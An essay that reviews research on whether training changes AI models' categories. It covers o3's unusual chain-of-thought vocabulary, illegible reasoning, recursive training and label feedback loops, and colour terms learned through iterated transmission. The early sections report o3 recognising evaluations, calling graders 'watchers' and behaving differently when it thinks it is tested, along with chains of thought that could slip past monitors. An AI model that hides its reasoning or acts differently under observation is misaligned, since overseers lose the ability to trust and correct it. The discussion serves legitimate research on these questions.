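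Schoen and Nitishinskaya classified the uses of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five sets of scenarios. Early in training the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. They conclude that the meaning of the terms changed during training. Finding such words took extensive manual review, because ordinary English words don't look out of place.

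This is better evidence than most, since it follows the same words through the training of one model and asks what they refer to. However, the share of uses that refer outside the scenario depends on two things:

p(outside | "watchers") ∝ p(outside) · p("watchers" | outside)

The first factor is how often the model mentions graders and other observers outside the story, and the second is how often it calls them "watchers" when it does. Suppose an early checkpoint mentions observers inside the story 90 times and graders outside it 10 times, and calls either kind "watchers" one time in ten. That makes 9 uses inside the story and 1 outside, so 10% are outside. If a later checkpoint mentions graders 210 times and everything else stays the same, there are 9 uses inside and 21 outside, so the outside share rises to 70% even though the model's rule for applying the word hasn't changed.

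These numbers are invented, but the model did begin to talk much more about being tested. Over the same period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which it recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. So part of the change in "watchers" may come from a change of topic. This explanation works less well for "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which don't normally refer to a hidden grader in English. The model seems to have extended the meanings of those words, probably by metaphor.

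The extended words probably don't pick out a group that is new to people. Most people would see at once what examiners, auditors and critics have in common. English has no everyday word for all the people and things that judge a performance from outside it, and "watchers" is a reasonable candidate. On that reading, the model is using a new label for a category people already have. The grouping could be less familiar, for instance if the model's "watchers" included any code that returns a number but left out a person reading the transcript. The post doesn't report whether people would sort new cases as the model does.

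The use of "Redwood" looks stranger. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR, which tests AI models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to organisations such as Redwood. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the model seems to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in their five sets of scenarios.

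The model may have a false belief about who wrote the tests, in which case the name still means what it always did. Or "Redwood" may have become a generic term, as "hoover" did for vacuum cleaners in Britain. The name would then cover more than it used to, but people already have a concept for that wider group, AI safety testing. Some uses fit neither explanation neatly. The model also mentioned "Redwood" alongside mine safety and a bot for pharmaceutical quality, mostly when recalling similar tasks that it may have made up. If no stable rule covers these uses, they are closer to degeneration.

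A better candidate for re-partitioning may be the distinction developers draw between training, in which a result changes the model, evaluation, in which the result is only measured, and deployment to users. The model seems not to make this distinction. In one chain of thought it referred to the same scenario as both an evaluation and a training environment, and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. The researchers also altered the model's internal states along a direction calculated from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. The effects were inconsistent, and in some tests, pushing in opposite directions changed the model's behaviour in the same way. The researchers take this as support for the idea that evaluation versus deployment isn't the right concept for this model.

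The model may group situations by whether its performance is being scored, rather than by the developers' categories. That would hardly be an alien way to think, since a pupil who tries equally hard in mock exams and real ones does much the same. A failed attempt to alter the model's internal states is also weak evidence for any particular grouping, and without the same experiment on an earlier checkpoint, there is no reason to think that reward training created it.

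### Words that may not mean anything

Other odd words in o3's chains of thought are much more conspicuous. In a 2025 paper on training models not to deceive their developers, Schoen and other colleagues compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more common in the reasoning. Such words were more frequent on hard science questions than in tests for deception, so they aren't specific to scenarios about being watched.

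A word's frequency isn't enough to show whether it has acquired a new meaning. Some uses are relabelling, because they make sense with a simple substitution. The model wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's, where a person would write "overrides", and in the later post it wrote "Myself want to pass" for "I want to pass". But in "They may test overshadow", "overshadow" has no clear meaning. In one test, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". A phrase that keeps recurring whole, with no apparent connection to the topic, doesn't distinguish one kind of thing from another, so it is probably degeneration.

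Reward training can make a meaningless word common. *DeepSeek-R1*'s method rewards a response as a whole, so a stray word that precedes a correct answer becomes more probable along with the steps that produced the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post, argues that reinforcement learning will by default lead to chains of thought with many tokens that don't help the model at all, though its author warns that parts of the argument may be wrong.

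Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show that such text was widespread. Of the 14 models Jose tested, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote illegible reasoning, with nonsensical phrases and random words, and then gave coherent answers. Claude models were more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions made the reasoning less legible. When Jose cut off the reasoning at a threshold of illegibility, accuracy fell by 53%. That suggests the rest of the text was useful, but the cut presumably also removed any sensible reasoning that came later, so the drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the strange words had meanings.

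The results for R1 now look unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment on 100 science questions, using the same code but a different company to run the model. The average illegibility score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 4.30 to 2.28. No response scored above 5, whereas over a quarter had scored about 7 or higher in the original paper. R1 also answered more questions correctly, and its error rate fell from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. So the original host had probably set the model up badly, and much of the apparent gibberish was a software fault rather than something R1 had learned.

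Jose replied that this was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but maintained that other results still suggest models get some use out of illegible reasoning. The study is now little help in deciding whether words gain new meanings, because its score measured how hard a text was to read. A model could use "watchers" for something new and still score well, or score badly even though every recognisable word had its normal sense.

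### Whether drift is the default

In 2026, Schoen and the pseudonymous writers nostalgebraist and 1a3orn debated how far other models should be expected to share o3's language. Schoen argues that training on outcome rewards produces significant semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. He compares o3's reasoning before safety training to private notes in a shorthand that has evolved over time, which the writer can follow and others can't, and he doesn't claim that models invent a new language from nothing. He attributes o3's strings of repeated words, such as "disclaim" and "illusions", almost entirely to the later safety training. If he is right, these most notorious examples of o3's strangeness are poor evidence about outcome rewards, and the main evidence for drift is words like "watchers".

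According to nostalgebraist, o3 is the outlier. Models from many other developers, including some that are more capable than o3 or have probably had more reinforcement learning, write chains of thought much closer to ordinary English. This suggests that o3's style came from particular choices in its training. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, doesn't use o3's odd vocabulary. GPT-5 uses some of it, but may have learned it from o3's text, so it can't be counted as an independent case.

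1a3orn thinks that most of the odd text imitates the way people write notes to themselves. When DeepSeek V3.2 solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it abbreviated the names, writing "Dg" for "dog" and "Fs" for "fish". These abbreviations took more tokens than the full names, since "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each and "Dg" and "Fs" are two. One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens and would have been 89 with the names written out. This suggests that the model was copying human shorthand rather than using a code that had evolved to save tokens, even though DeepSeek had penalised long reasoning. The Chinese homophone error in the same model's reasoning supports this explanation. The abbreviations are also a clear case of relabelling, with one short form per name. 1a3orn accepts that a model might give a word like "watchers" a more specialised sense, but regards this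 as jargon.

Comparing models can't easily settle the argument, because developers may have trained the chain of thought directly. Schoen suspects that this is why Claude's reasoning is so readable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* provides some support for this. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Later models can also inherit a readable style by training on the reasoning of earlier ones. DeepSeek openly trained R1's reasoning to be readable, but outsiders don't know whether most other companies did something similar.

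The confound weakens nostalgebraist's comparison but doesn't support Schoen's conclusion, because a readable model with an unknown training history isn't evidence for either side. As nostalgebraist objects, if hidden training can explain every readable model, it is unclear what observation would count against the claim that drift is the default. Direct training also doesn't reliably produce readable text. By Schoen's own account, OpenAI's safety training worked directly on o3's chains of thought and made the repetition worse.

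R1-Zero is the closest to a clean test, because it was trained without worked examples or a reward for language. Its reasoning was hard to read, but its developers didn't report whether any word had changed its meaning. So there is good evidence that words changed their use in one large model, and in small agents under the same kind of pressure. The claim that this happens by default in large models is plausible but is based on very few cases.

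### From a new use to a new concept

Even if every reported change of use is real, a further step separates it from a change in the model's concepts. Let w be a word, x a case and g a group that the model sorts cases into. If the model's choice of word depends only on the group, then

p(w | x) = Σ_g p(g | x) · p(w | g)

where p(g | x) is how the model sorts the case and p(w | g) is what it calls the group. Researchers observe the left side. Training can change it through either factor, and only a change in the first is re-partitioning.

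Suppose a model starts to use "punk" for both children and dogs. It may still sort them as it did before, just as the agents in the toy game reused words and still told the values apart. Using one word for both is therefore weak evidence that the model has merged the two concepts.

A split is more informative. If a model treats two cases as equally good members of the same group, the formula gives them the same chance of each word. So if it consistently uses "punk" for children indoors and "child" for children outdoors, it must be distinguishing them somehow. But the distinction need not be new. English speakers call both their mother's sister and their father's sister "aunt" and know which is which, so adopting separate words wouldn't change their concepts.

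Lee and colleagues' agent used "punk" for 15 of 35 children and something else for the other 20. If nothing set the 15 apart from the other 20, the agent had more than one name for the same group. If something did, the agent may have been dividing children in a new way, or it may have been following a difference in the French, where one caption has "un enfant" and another has "un petit enfant". The published count isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

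A word's new use can also be limited to one setting. The models in Jose's study wrote odd reasoning and then answered in normal English. Faulty hosting may explain some of the oddity, but a similar pattern in o3 would suggest that the model writes differently in its private reasoning, much as a doctor might write "pt" in a chart and say "patient" to the family. If reward training had changed what o3 counts as a grader, the change should also affect its answers to direct questions about graders, whatever words it used.

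## The view that losing rare cases itself moves category boundaries

Semantic drift needs a reward that leaves a model free to change how it uses words, but a category might also change without such a reward. If a learner infers a category's boundary from how much its members vary, losing the unusual members will move the boundary, even if every surviving example keeps its human label. The boundary would move in the next model, which learns from the narrowed model's output. This is the strongest challenge to the distinction between narrowing and re-partitioning, because it makes narrowing a cause of re-partitioning.

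### A boundary that depends on spread

Suppose a learner tells cups from bowls by width alone. On its scale a typical cup has width 0 and a typical bowl has width 4. The widths of each kind follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for cups and 2 for bowls, and the two kinds are equally common. The learner estimates these figures from examples, then assigns a new vessel to whichever kind makes its width more probable. The boundary is the width x at which the two are tied:

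x²/2 = (x − 4)²/8 + ln 2

The left side measures how badly the width fits cups and the right side how badly it fits bowls. The solution between the two means is 1.66. (The other solution, −4.33, hardly matters because almost no vessels are that narrow.)

The table gives the boundary that the next learner would infer if the examples became less varied and the two kinds stayed equally common.

| Change in the examples | Deviation of cups | Deviation of bowls | Boundary |
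|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.66 |
| Bowls become as uniform as cups | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Both deviations halve | 0.5 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Bowls wider than 6 disappear | 1 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| Cups become nearly identical | 0.1 | 2 | 0.31 |

Losing the bowls wider than 6 lowers the average width of a bowl to 3.42. This moves the boundary between cups and bowls to 2.00, even though every missing bowl was more than 4 units away from it. A vessel of width 1.8 that was a bowl is now a cup, although nobody relabelled anything. About 3% of the original vessels change category in this way.

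The size of the shift depends on how evenly the two kinds narrow. If their deviations had started equal and shrunk together, the boundary would have stayed at 2.00. If both keep shrinking in proportion from 1 and 2, the boundary approaches 1.33. If only the cups narrow, until their deviation is 0.1, about three quarters of the original cups are classified as bowls, because only vessels very close to the typical cup still fit.

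A learner could instead store the boundary directly, as the rule "anything wider than 1.66 is a bowl". The spread of the examples then doesn't affect the boundary, at least until the learner trains again. If it retrained on labelled examples that included none between 1 and 3, any boundary in that gap would fit them, and a learner that chose the midpoint would move its boundary to 2.00.

It is unclear which of these learners a language model resembles. Training on questions such as "Is this a bowl?" should teach the rule fairly directly, but a model that learns the word from sentences about typical bowls may depend more on how much those bowls vary. Both probably happen, to degrees that vary by category. The earlier argument that resampling preserves consistent labels is still correct, but it covers only the cases that remain in the data.

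### Samples that fall between categories

Image generators suggest another way a boundary could move. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. At each step it follows an estimate of the score, the direction in which the image would become more probable.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on numbers from three clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between two neighbouring clusters is ten standard deviations from both, so real data almost never fall there, but some of the model's 100 million samples did. Between clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other, but the network learned a gradual switch.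 When the researchers generated samples with the true score instead, none fell in between. In-between samples were rarer when the model had more training data or the clusters were further apart.

The sampling method also matters. According to *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026), the common DDIM method, which adds no noise during sampling, can leave samples stuck near the midpoint, while the random noise in the older DDPM method helps free them.

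Recursive training makes the problem worse. Aithal and colleagues arranged 25 clusters of points in a grid and trained each new generation of the model only on 100,000 samples from the previous one. By generation 20 the clusters had almost merged into one. They also trained models on simple images containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the first model's images contained the same shape twice, and this share rose steeply over the generations. The model's predictions tended to fluctuate late in the process of producing such an image, so the researchers could filter out 95% of these images while keeping 95% of the valid ones. Filtering before each round of training slowed the increase.

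In-between samples add variety instead of removing it, so they don't show that losing rare cases moves a boundary. There is an indirect connection, since less data led to more in-between samples, and a category that has lost many of its examples may therefore be more prone to them. The experiments with clusters and shapes also involved no category names, and nobody tested how the later models would sort anything. If cups and bowls merged into a continuous range of vessels, a learner without labels might no longer find two groups, though one with labels could still divide the range, as people do with colours.

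Some in-between samples are intentional. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites work in which researchers steered a diffusion model towards combinations of attributes missing from its training data.

A later experiment comes closer to testing category boundaries. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained six generations of diffusion models on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities. They fed each generation's images to the first model and examined its internal representations. The groups of images became harder to separate from one generation to the next. But a clustering algorithm had assigned the groups, so they may not match the categories people would use. And because the first model produced all the representations, the result shows that its representations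 of later images were more alike, but doesn't establish that later models had different category boundaries.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to train a classifier on real images and discard any synthetic image it can't classify confidently. This should help keep the original groups apart, but it would presumably also discard genuine borderline members, which would narrow the distribution.

### Classifiers that train on their own labels

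If a model labels a set of pictures and then trains on those labels, its categories can change while the pictures stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems*, ran this loop on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The first classifier learned from human labels. The model supplied half the supervision for the next generation and all of it after that, up to 25 generations.

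Zhang also sharpened the labels with a temperature of 0.1, which usually means raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling. If a classifier assigned 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", the sharpened label would be 98% "cat", so most of the classifier's uncertainty would be missing from the next classifier's training data.

Accuracy peaked at 37.4% and then fell to 25.7%. Calibration error, the gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right, rose above 0.6. Tail coverage, which Zhang defines as the share of poorly supported categories that still receive a probability above a threshold, fell to 0.15.

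Since the pictures were fixed, these changes must be in p(c | x), the way the classifier sorts them. They could be either re-partitioning or degeneration. The low tail coverage suggests that the classifier had nearly stopped using some categories. If it consistently called trucks cars, it had re-partitioned by merging two categories, but if it scattered trucks over all the other categories, it had degenerated and had no stable rule. The published figures don't show which category the classifier assigned to each picture.

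Zhang calls this a stress test, and its conditions were severe. Even the peak accuracy was low for CIFAR-10, on which good classifiers exceed 90%. When Zhang reduced the influence of model-made labels as the classifier's predictions became less varied, accuracy reached 79.1%. These figures come from an early version of the paper, in which another experiment was still unfinished. The experiment is reasonable evidence that unchecked self-labelling can ruin a classifier's categories, but it doesn't show that narrowing was the cause, because no rare pictures were missing.

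### Label loops that amplify a bias

In practice, people and models both contribute labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a loop in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. The inputs always come from the same distribution.

Their example uses photographs of health workers that don't show whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. Suppose two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label will label all of them "nurse". If models supply 80% of the new labels, about 93% of them will be "nurse", which gives the next model even less evidence for "doctor". A model that instead labels a random two thirds of the photographs "nurse" keeps the original proportion. It mislabels many individuals but adds no bias to the data.

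Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then however many rounds there are,

total drift ≤ δ · (m + k)/m

With 80% model-made labels, the limit is 5δ, and with 50% it is 2δ. Without any human labels, m is zero and there is no limit.

In a test on CIFAR-like images, half of them dogs, the drift was tiny. Over 90 rounds, the share of images classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels were model-made and by 0.3 points when 50% were. The classifier's accuracy improved over the same period because the dataset was growing.

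The result was very different for imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with activities and the people doing them. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which women are the majority, such as cooking. The human labels were 70% women overall, but the first model's predictions were 90% women. δ is therefore about 20 points, and even the smaller limit, 40 points, would allow every prediction to be "woman", which is only 30 points above the human labels. After 16 rounds, predictions were 97% women with 80% model-made labels and 95% with 50%. For activities in which men are the majority, predictions shifted towards men.

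At 97%, the model must be labelling at least 27 of every 30 men in these photographs as women. But the first model, which had trained only on human labels, already mislabelled at least 20 of the 30. The loop therefore made an existing error worse, and most of the error came from ordinary training.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, call such changes "model-induced distribution shifts" and likewise conclude that training on synthetic data amplifies bias.

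### A language model that sorts biographies

Taori and Hashimoto also ran their loop on GPT-2, but they measured the toxicity of its text and how many quotation marks it used, neither of which shows how the model sorts things into categories. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a more recent paper by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), does test this. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies by continuing the first 30 tokens of the human ones, trained it on the results, and repeated the process five times.

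After each round, the researchers gave the model human-written biographies that it hadn't trained on and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They recorded how often it recognised each profession for men and for women, and combined the differences into a single score. A higher score means less equal recognition.

| | After human biographies | After 1 synthetic round | After 5 synthetic rounds |
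|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 13.18 | 15.84 | 19.38 |
| Correct professions | 80.1% | 80.8% | 77.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 42.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% |

The gap widened in the first round, before the other two scores had changed much. It moved further in favour of women for nurses and of men for professors. The test used human text throughout, so the model had changed how it sorted the same kind of case. This is the most direct evidence here that recursive training can shift a language model's categories.

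The evidence has weaknesses, though. When the model wrote biographies from three complete human examples instead, the gap rose to 18.82 in the second round but was back to 13.45 by the fifth. By then its MMLU score was 24.6%, no better than guessing among four options. A model that is partly guessing will tend to treat men and women alike, so the gap may have shrunk because the model had degenerated.

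In separate runs, Proskurina and colleagues restarted training from the same earlier model each time so that changes to its weights wouldn't accumulate. After five rounds, the gap was 17.92 with the 30-token openings and 18.90 with the complete examples. With the openings, the gap reached 17.51 after one round and then fluctuated, which looks more like a single jump than a steady drift.

The loss of rare cases may not explain the change either. The 30-token openings would often have included a name or a pronoun, so male nurses probably remained in the training data in roughly their original numbers. For most professions, vocabulary variety also changed only modestly, while the gender gap changed a lot. The continuations may instead have made male nurses sound more like physicians as the model typically describes them, although the experiment didn't test this.

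### Edge shifts and new dividing lines

Defenders of the distinction can accept that boundaries move and reply that a small shift at the edge leaves the category much as it was. People disagree about where cups end and bowls begin, and somebody who put the boundary at 2.00 instead of 1.66 would not seem to have a strange concept of a bowl. A stranger change would be to start sorting by something that had been irrelevant, such as colour. Suppose the learner calls a vessel a bowl whenever

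width + v · blueness > t

An edge shift changes t, and a new dividing dimension appears when v becomes nonzero. The earlier calculation could produce only an edge shift, because its learner's only input was vessel width.

The reply is weaker for real models, which take in many features at once. In imSitu, the model probably used the activity as evidence of gender, and the loop strengthened that tendency. In the biographies, gender came to influence the model's choice of profession more. In both cases, the rare examples keep v small. If men who cook disappeared from the photographs, activity and gender would coincide and a new learner would have no evidence against relying on activity, just as lost cases in general can no longer rule out rival extensions.

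Even so, people also associate nursing with women. A model that relies too heavily on this association exaggerates a human habit, so it doesn't threaten human-relative naturalness in the way that sorting cups by a feature people can't perceive would. None of these experiments tested for a category boundary that people would find unnatural.

Another reply is that human labels or real data can keep a boundary from moving. Taori and Hashimoto's limit and the recovery in Zhang's experiment both support this. The reply fails if there are no human labels, or if the first model is already badly biased, as with imSitu. Even if it holds on average, it can fail for a particular category. If people supply 20% of all labels but none for vessels between 1 and 3, their labels do little to fix the boundary between cups and bowls. If only one of two neighbouring categories narrows, the boundary can move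 so far that ordinary members change category, as when most of the cups became bowls.

For language models, a complete absence of human data is unlikely. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed what had been published about the Llama, GPT and Phi families and found that developers reuse earlier data and add new material from the web. Those disclosures became much less specific after 2023, and they don't show whether the retained text includes enough borderline cases. Vu and colleagues also found that training on other models' output can expose a model to concepts missing from its own data, so a model might regain a lost case this way. That is less likely if the models lose the same cases, and the eight models that Liu and Han trained on a shared pool of text drifted in nearly the same direction.

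## The view that repeated transmission favours human-like categories

A shift in a category boundary could also bring it closer to human usage. In experiments on how languages evolve, each learner is taught from the previous learner's output, and in several of these experiments colour words that began with random meanings came to resemble those of real languages. On this view, recursive training can re-partition concepts, and the learners' inductive bias determines which way the boundaries move. If models share the human bias, training them on each other's output might even repair a distorted category.

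### How a chain of learners forgets its starting point

In iterated learning, a learner sees some examples of a language and then produces new examples, which teach the next learner. The review *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) explains that the examples never cover the whole language, so each learner has to generalise from a limited sample. This limit, called the transmission bottleneck, is why the language changes from one generation to the next.

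Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, summarise a 2007 result by Griffiths and Kalish that such a chain converges to the prior if the learners are Bayesian and share the same prior and assumptions about how languages produce examples. After many generations, the probability that a learner holds a particular language equals that language's prior probability. This requires each learner to choose a language by sampling from its posterior.

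Suppose "bird" might mean either feathered animals or flying animals, and every learner starts with a prior of 0.8 for the feathered rule and 0.2 for the flying rule. Each learner hears its teacher label one penguin. Teachers with the feathered rule call the penguin a bird 90% of the time, and teachers with the flying rule say that it isn't one 90% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the learner's probability for the feathered rule is

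after "bird": 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973

after "not a bird": 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308

The learner picks a rule with these probabilities and then labels a penguin for the next learner. A learner whose teacher has the feathered rule ends up with the same rule 90.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308). If the teacher has the flying rule, the learner still ends up with the feathered rule 37.4% of the time. So if x is the probability of the feathered rule in one generation, its probability in the next is

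0.374 + 0.532x

This equals x only when x is 0.8, and each generation closes a little under half of the remaining gap.

| Generation | Chance of the feathered rule, if the first teacher has it | Chance of the feathered rule, if the first teacher has the flying rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 91% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 57% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

In the resampling models of tail loss, a missing word could never come back, and an item's chance of being the last one remaining depended on how common it was at the start. Here a learner can adopt a rule that its teacher didn't have, so the starting point stops mattering. If the prior favoured the flying rule by 0.8 to 0.2, a chain that began with the ordinary human meaning of "bird" would end with the flying rule 80% of the time. That would be re-partitioning, even though nothing rewarded the change and the data still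 included penguins.

More data per generation slows the process. If each learner hears five labels instead of one, the chain ends in the same place but takes about 17 generations to get halfway there, instead of about one. Human data can prevent the chain from reaching that end point. When the prior favours the flying rule, that rule's long-run share is 80%. If half of the learners instead hear their labels from people who use the feathered rule, the share falls to 51% with one label per learner and to 6% with five.

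The result also depends on how learners choose a rule. If each learner in the example always took the more probable rule, it would adopt whichever rule matched the label it received, and the chain would end at 50% whatever the prior. If the labels were right only 75% of the time, the same learner would pick the feathered rule whichever label it received, and the chain would stay at 100%. Real models are not exactly Bayesian and may not sample as the theorem requires, so the theorem is better treated as a reason to expect the bias to matter a lot than as a forecast of exact proportions.

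Language models that train on their own text provide some evidence for this view. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) attributes the effects of recursive training to a bias towards simplicity combined with a transmission bottleneck. By the tenth generation, the models mostly used subject–verb–object order and regular word forms, with fewer kinds of grammatical construction. The change closely followed a curve from earlier research on people (R² = 0.94). The paper doesn't settle whether the bias has the same causes in models and people. Grammar also isn't categorisation, but replacing irregular forms with regular ones does look like an effect of the learner's own biases.

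### The trade-off between simplicity and accuracy

Most of the experiments on categories use colour, because researchers have unusually good human data for it. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name 330 standard colour chips. In 2013, Xu and colleagues had people learn invented colour words from a sample of chips, label the whole set, and pass some of their labels on to the next person. They ran 20 chains of 13 generations, each with two to six words. The words began with random meanings and became more like the colour words in the survey.

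To describe what changes, Imel and Zaslavsky use the information bottleneck, a measure of how well a vocabulary balances simplicity against accuracy. Let M be the speaker's mental impression of a colour, which is slightly blurred because perception is imprecise, W the word the speaker chooses, and U the actual colour. The best vocabulary minimises

I(M; W) − β · I(W; U)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. I(M; W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, I(W; U) is its accuracy, and β sets how much accuracy is worth.

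A language with a single word for all colours scores zero on both complexity and accuracy. A language with two equally common words and a sharp boundary between them has a complexity of 1 bit. If the words divide light colours from dark ones, a listener can rule out half the chips and knows roughly what kind of colour to look for. If they divide the chips at random, complexity is still 1 bit, but the listener learns far less because each word covers colours from all over the range. For each level of complexity there is a maximum possible accuracy, and human languages come close to it. The languages in the survey range in complexity from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, about the same as two to six equally common words with sharp boundaries.

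However, a colour vocabulary can be efficient by this measure without resembling human ones. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems* (2023), Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier built 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing central colours at random and letting each word apply to the colours around one of them. These were more efficient than the human vocabularies on average, but 38% were quite unlike any language in the survey. A model could therefore re-partition colours into an equally efficient system that no people use.

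### Agents that learn colour words without human text

Carlsson and colleagues then tested whether transmission favours the human systems among the efficient ones. Their agents were small neural networks with 25 hidden units and no exposure to human language. Each new speaker learned from 300 colour–word pairs produced by the previous speaker. It then played a game in which a listener guessed the colour from the speaker's word, and both received a higher reward the closer the guess was. The speaker then produced the training pairs for the next generation, and the process continued for up to 250 generations.

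The vocabularies became efficient, stayed within the human range of complexity, and resembled human vocabularies more than the artificial ones did. In chains that started from the artificial vocabularies least like human ones, the average distance to the nearest human system fell from 0.38 to 0.25, where 0 means identical.

Both parts of the procedure mattered. Transmission without the game tended to produce vocabularies simpler than human ones, and about 6% used one word for all colours. When models played the game without transmission, many of the vocabularies were more complex than any language in the survey. So learning from another model's output pushes towards fewer distinctions, and something else has to keep the useful ones. Here the need to communicate in the game did that, but ordinary recursive training on text has no such game.

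The agents did not always end up with a human system. Among vocabularies with four words, 7% belonged to a group that typically had separate words for blue and green but no clear word for dark colours, a combination absent from the survey. With three words, the agents usually reached a human-like system even though a different system is theoretically the most efficient. This suggests that transmission contributes something beyond efficiency.

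Newer studies start from conditions closer to those of a language model. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025), agents first learn English colour names from about 12,400 examples of people playing a similar game, then train on communication. They reproduce human naming patterns well, and their naming changes when the game requires finer distinctions. The study measures semantic drift by comparing the average colour that agents and people call by each name. A low score doesn't rule out a changed boundary, because a category could grow or shrink evenly around the same centre.

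*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) notes another risk, that neural networks tend to overuse frequent categories and distinguish too little among rare ones. It also measures whether categories are convex, meaning that any colour lying between two members is also a member. Human colour categories are mostly convex, but convexity isn't enough to make categories efficient or human-like. Carlsson and colleagues divided the chips into stripes by hue alone, which produced categories that were convex and easy to learn but had neither property.

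### Colour categories passed between language models

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the human experiment with large language models. They gave a model a few dozen colours labelled with made-up words, had it label all 330 chips, and used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. In the prompt, they described each colour only as a set of numerical features, without mentioning colour. They tested vocabularies of up to 14 words on Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all of which are now several model generations old.

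In all four models, random vocabularies became more efficient and more like human ones, mostly within about four generations. The chips stayed the same while their grouping changed, so this is a clear case of repeated transmission changing p(c | x).

Gemini's final vocabularies covered about the same range of complexity as human languages. The other three models' final vocabularies were efficient but simple, much like those of Carlsson and colleagues' agents under transmission without communication. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the task requires a strong ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The 14-word condition used 84 examples, and most models immediately resorted to a simple system. Smaller models tended to produce degenerate systems.

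A simple vocabulary can look human merely because its categories are compact. To test for this, Imel and Zaslavsky rotated the final vocabularies around the colour wheel, which keeps the categories' shapes but applies them to different hues. Rotation made Gemini's vocabularies significantly less efficient and less like human languages, so their original boundaries were in human-like places. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

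"Human-like" means similar to some human language, not necessarily the one the model started with. The chains in both studies began with random or artificial vocabularies, so they show where transmission leads but not whether it would preserve English categories. If a chain began with English and ended with only three colour words, many colours would have changed category. The new categories would keep their human-relative naturalness, because some people already sort colours that way, but an English speaker might find the model hard to use.

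### How human the categories are to begin with

If the learner's bias decides the direction, it matters how closely a model's categories match human ones before any recursive training. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 330 chips as colour codes and asked it to choose among 15 names, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They compared its answers with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, using a score on which 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, better than GPT-3's 0.39 and 0.35. Two separate groups of English speakers scored about 0.74 against each other.

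GPT-4 also distinguished the two Russian blues, but with a different boundary between them. Its main answer was *siniy* for 18 chips, compared with 29 for people, and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 26. In English, it called 46 chips turquoise, compared with 15 for people. People would still recognise these categories, despite the large differences at their edges.

Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 models, most of them newer than GPT-4, on English colour names. Gemini 2.0 and the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B came close to English, but many models, including some very large ones, made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Two of the models that didn't match English had categories resembling those of languages in the World Color Survey. Imel and Zaslavsky followed the training of one model, Olmo 2 32B, and found that most of its improvement came during instruction tuning rather than pre-training.

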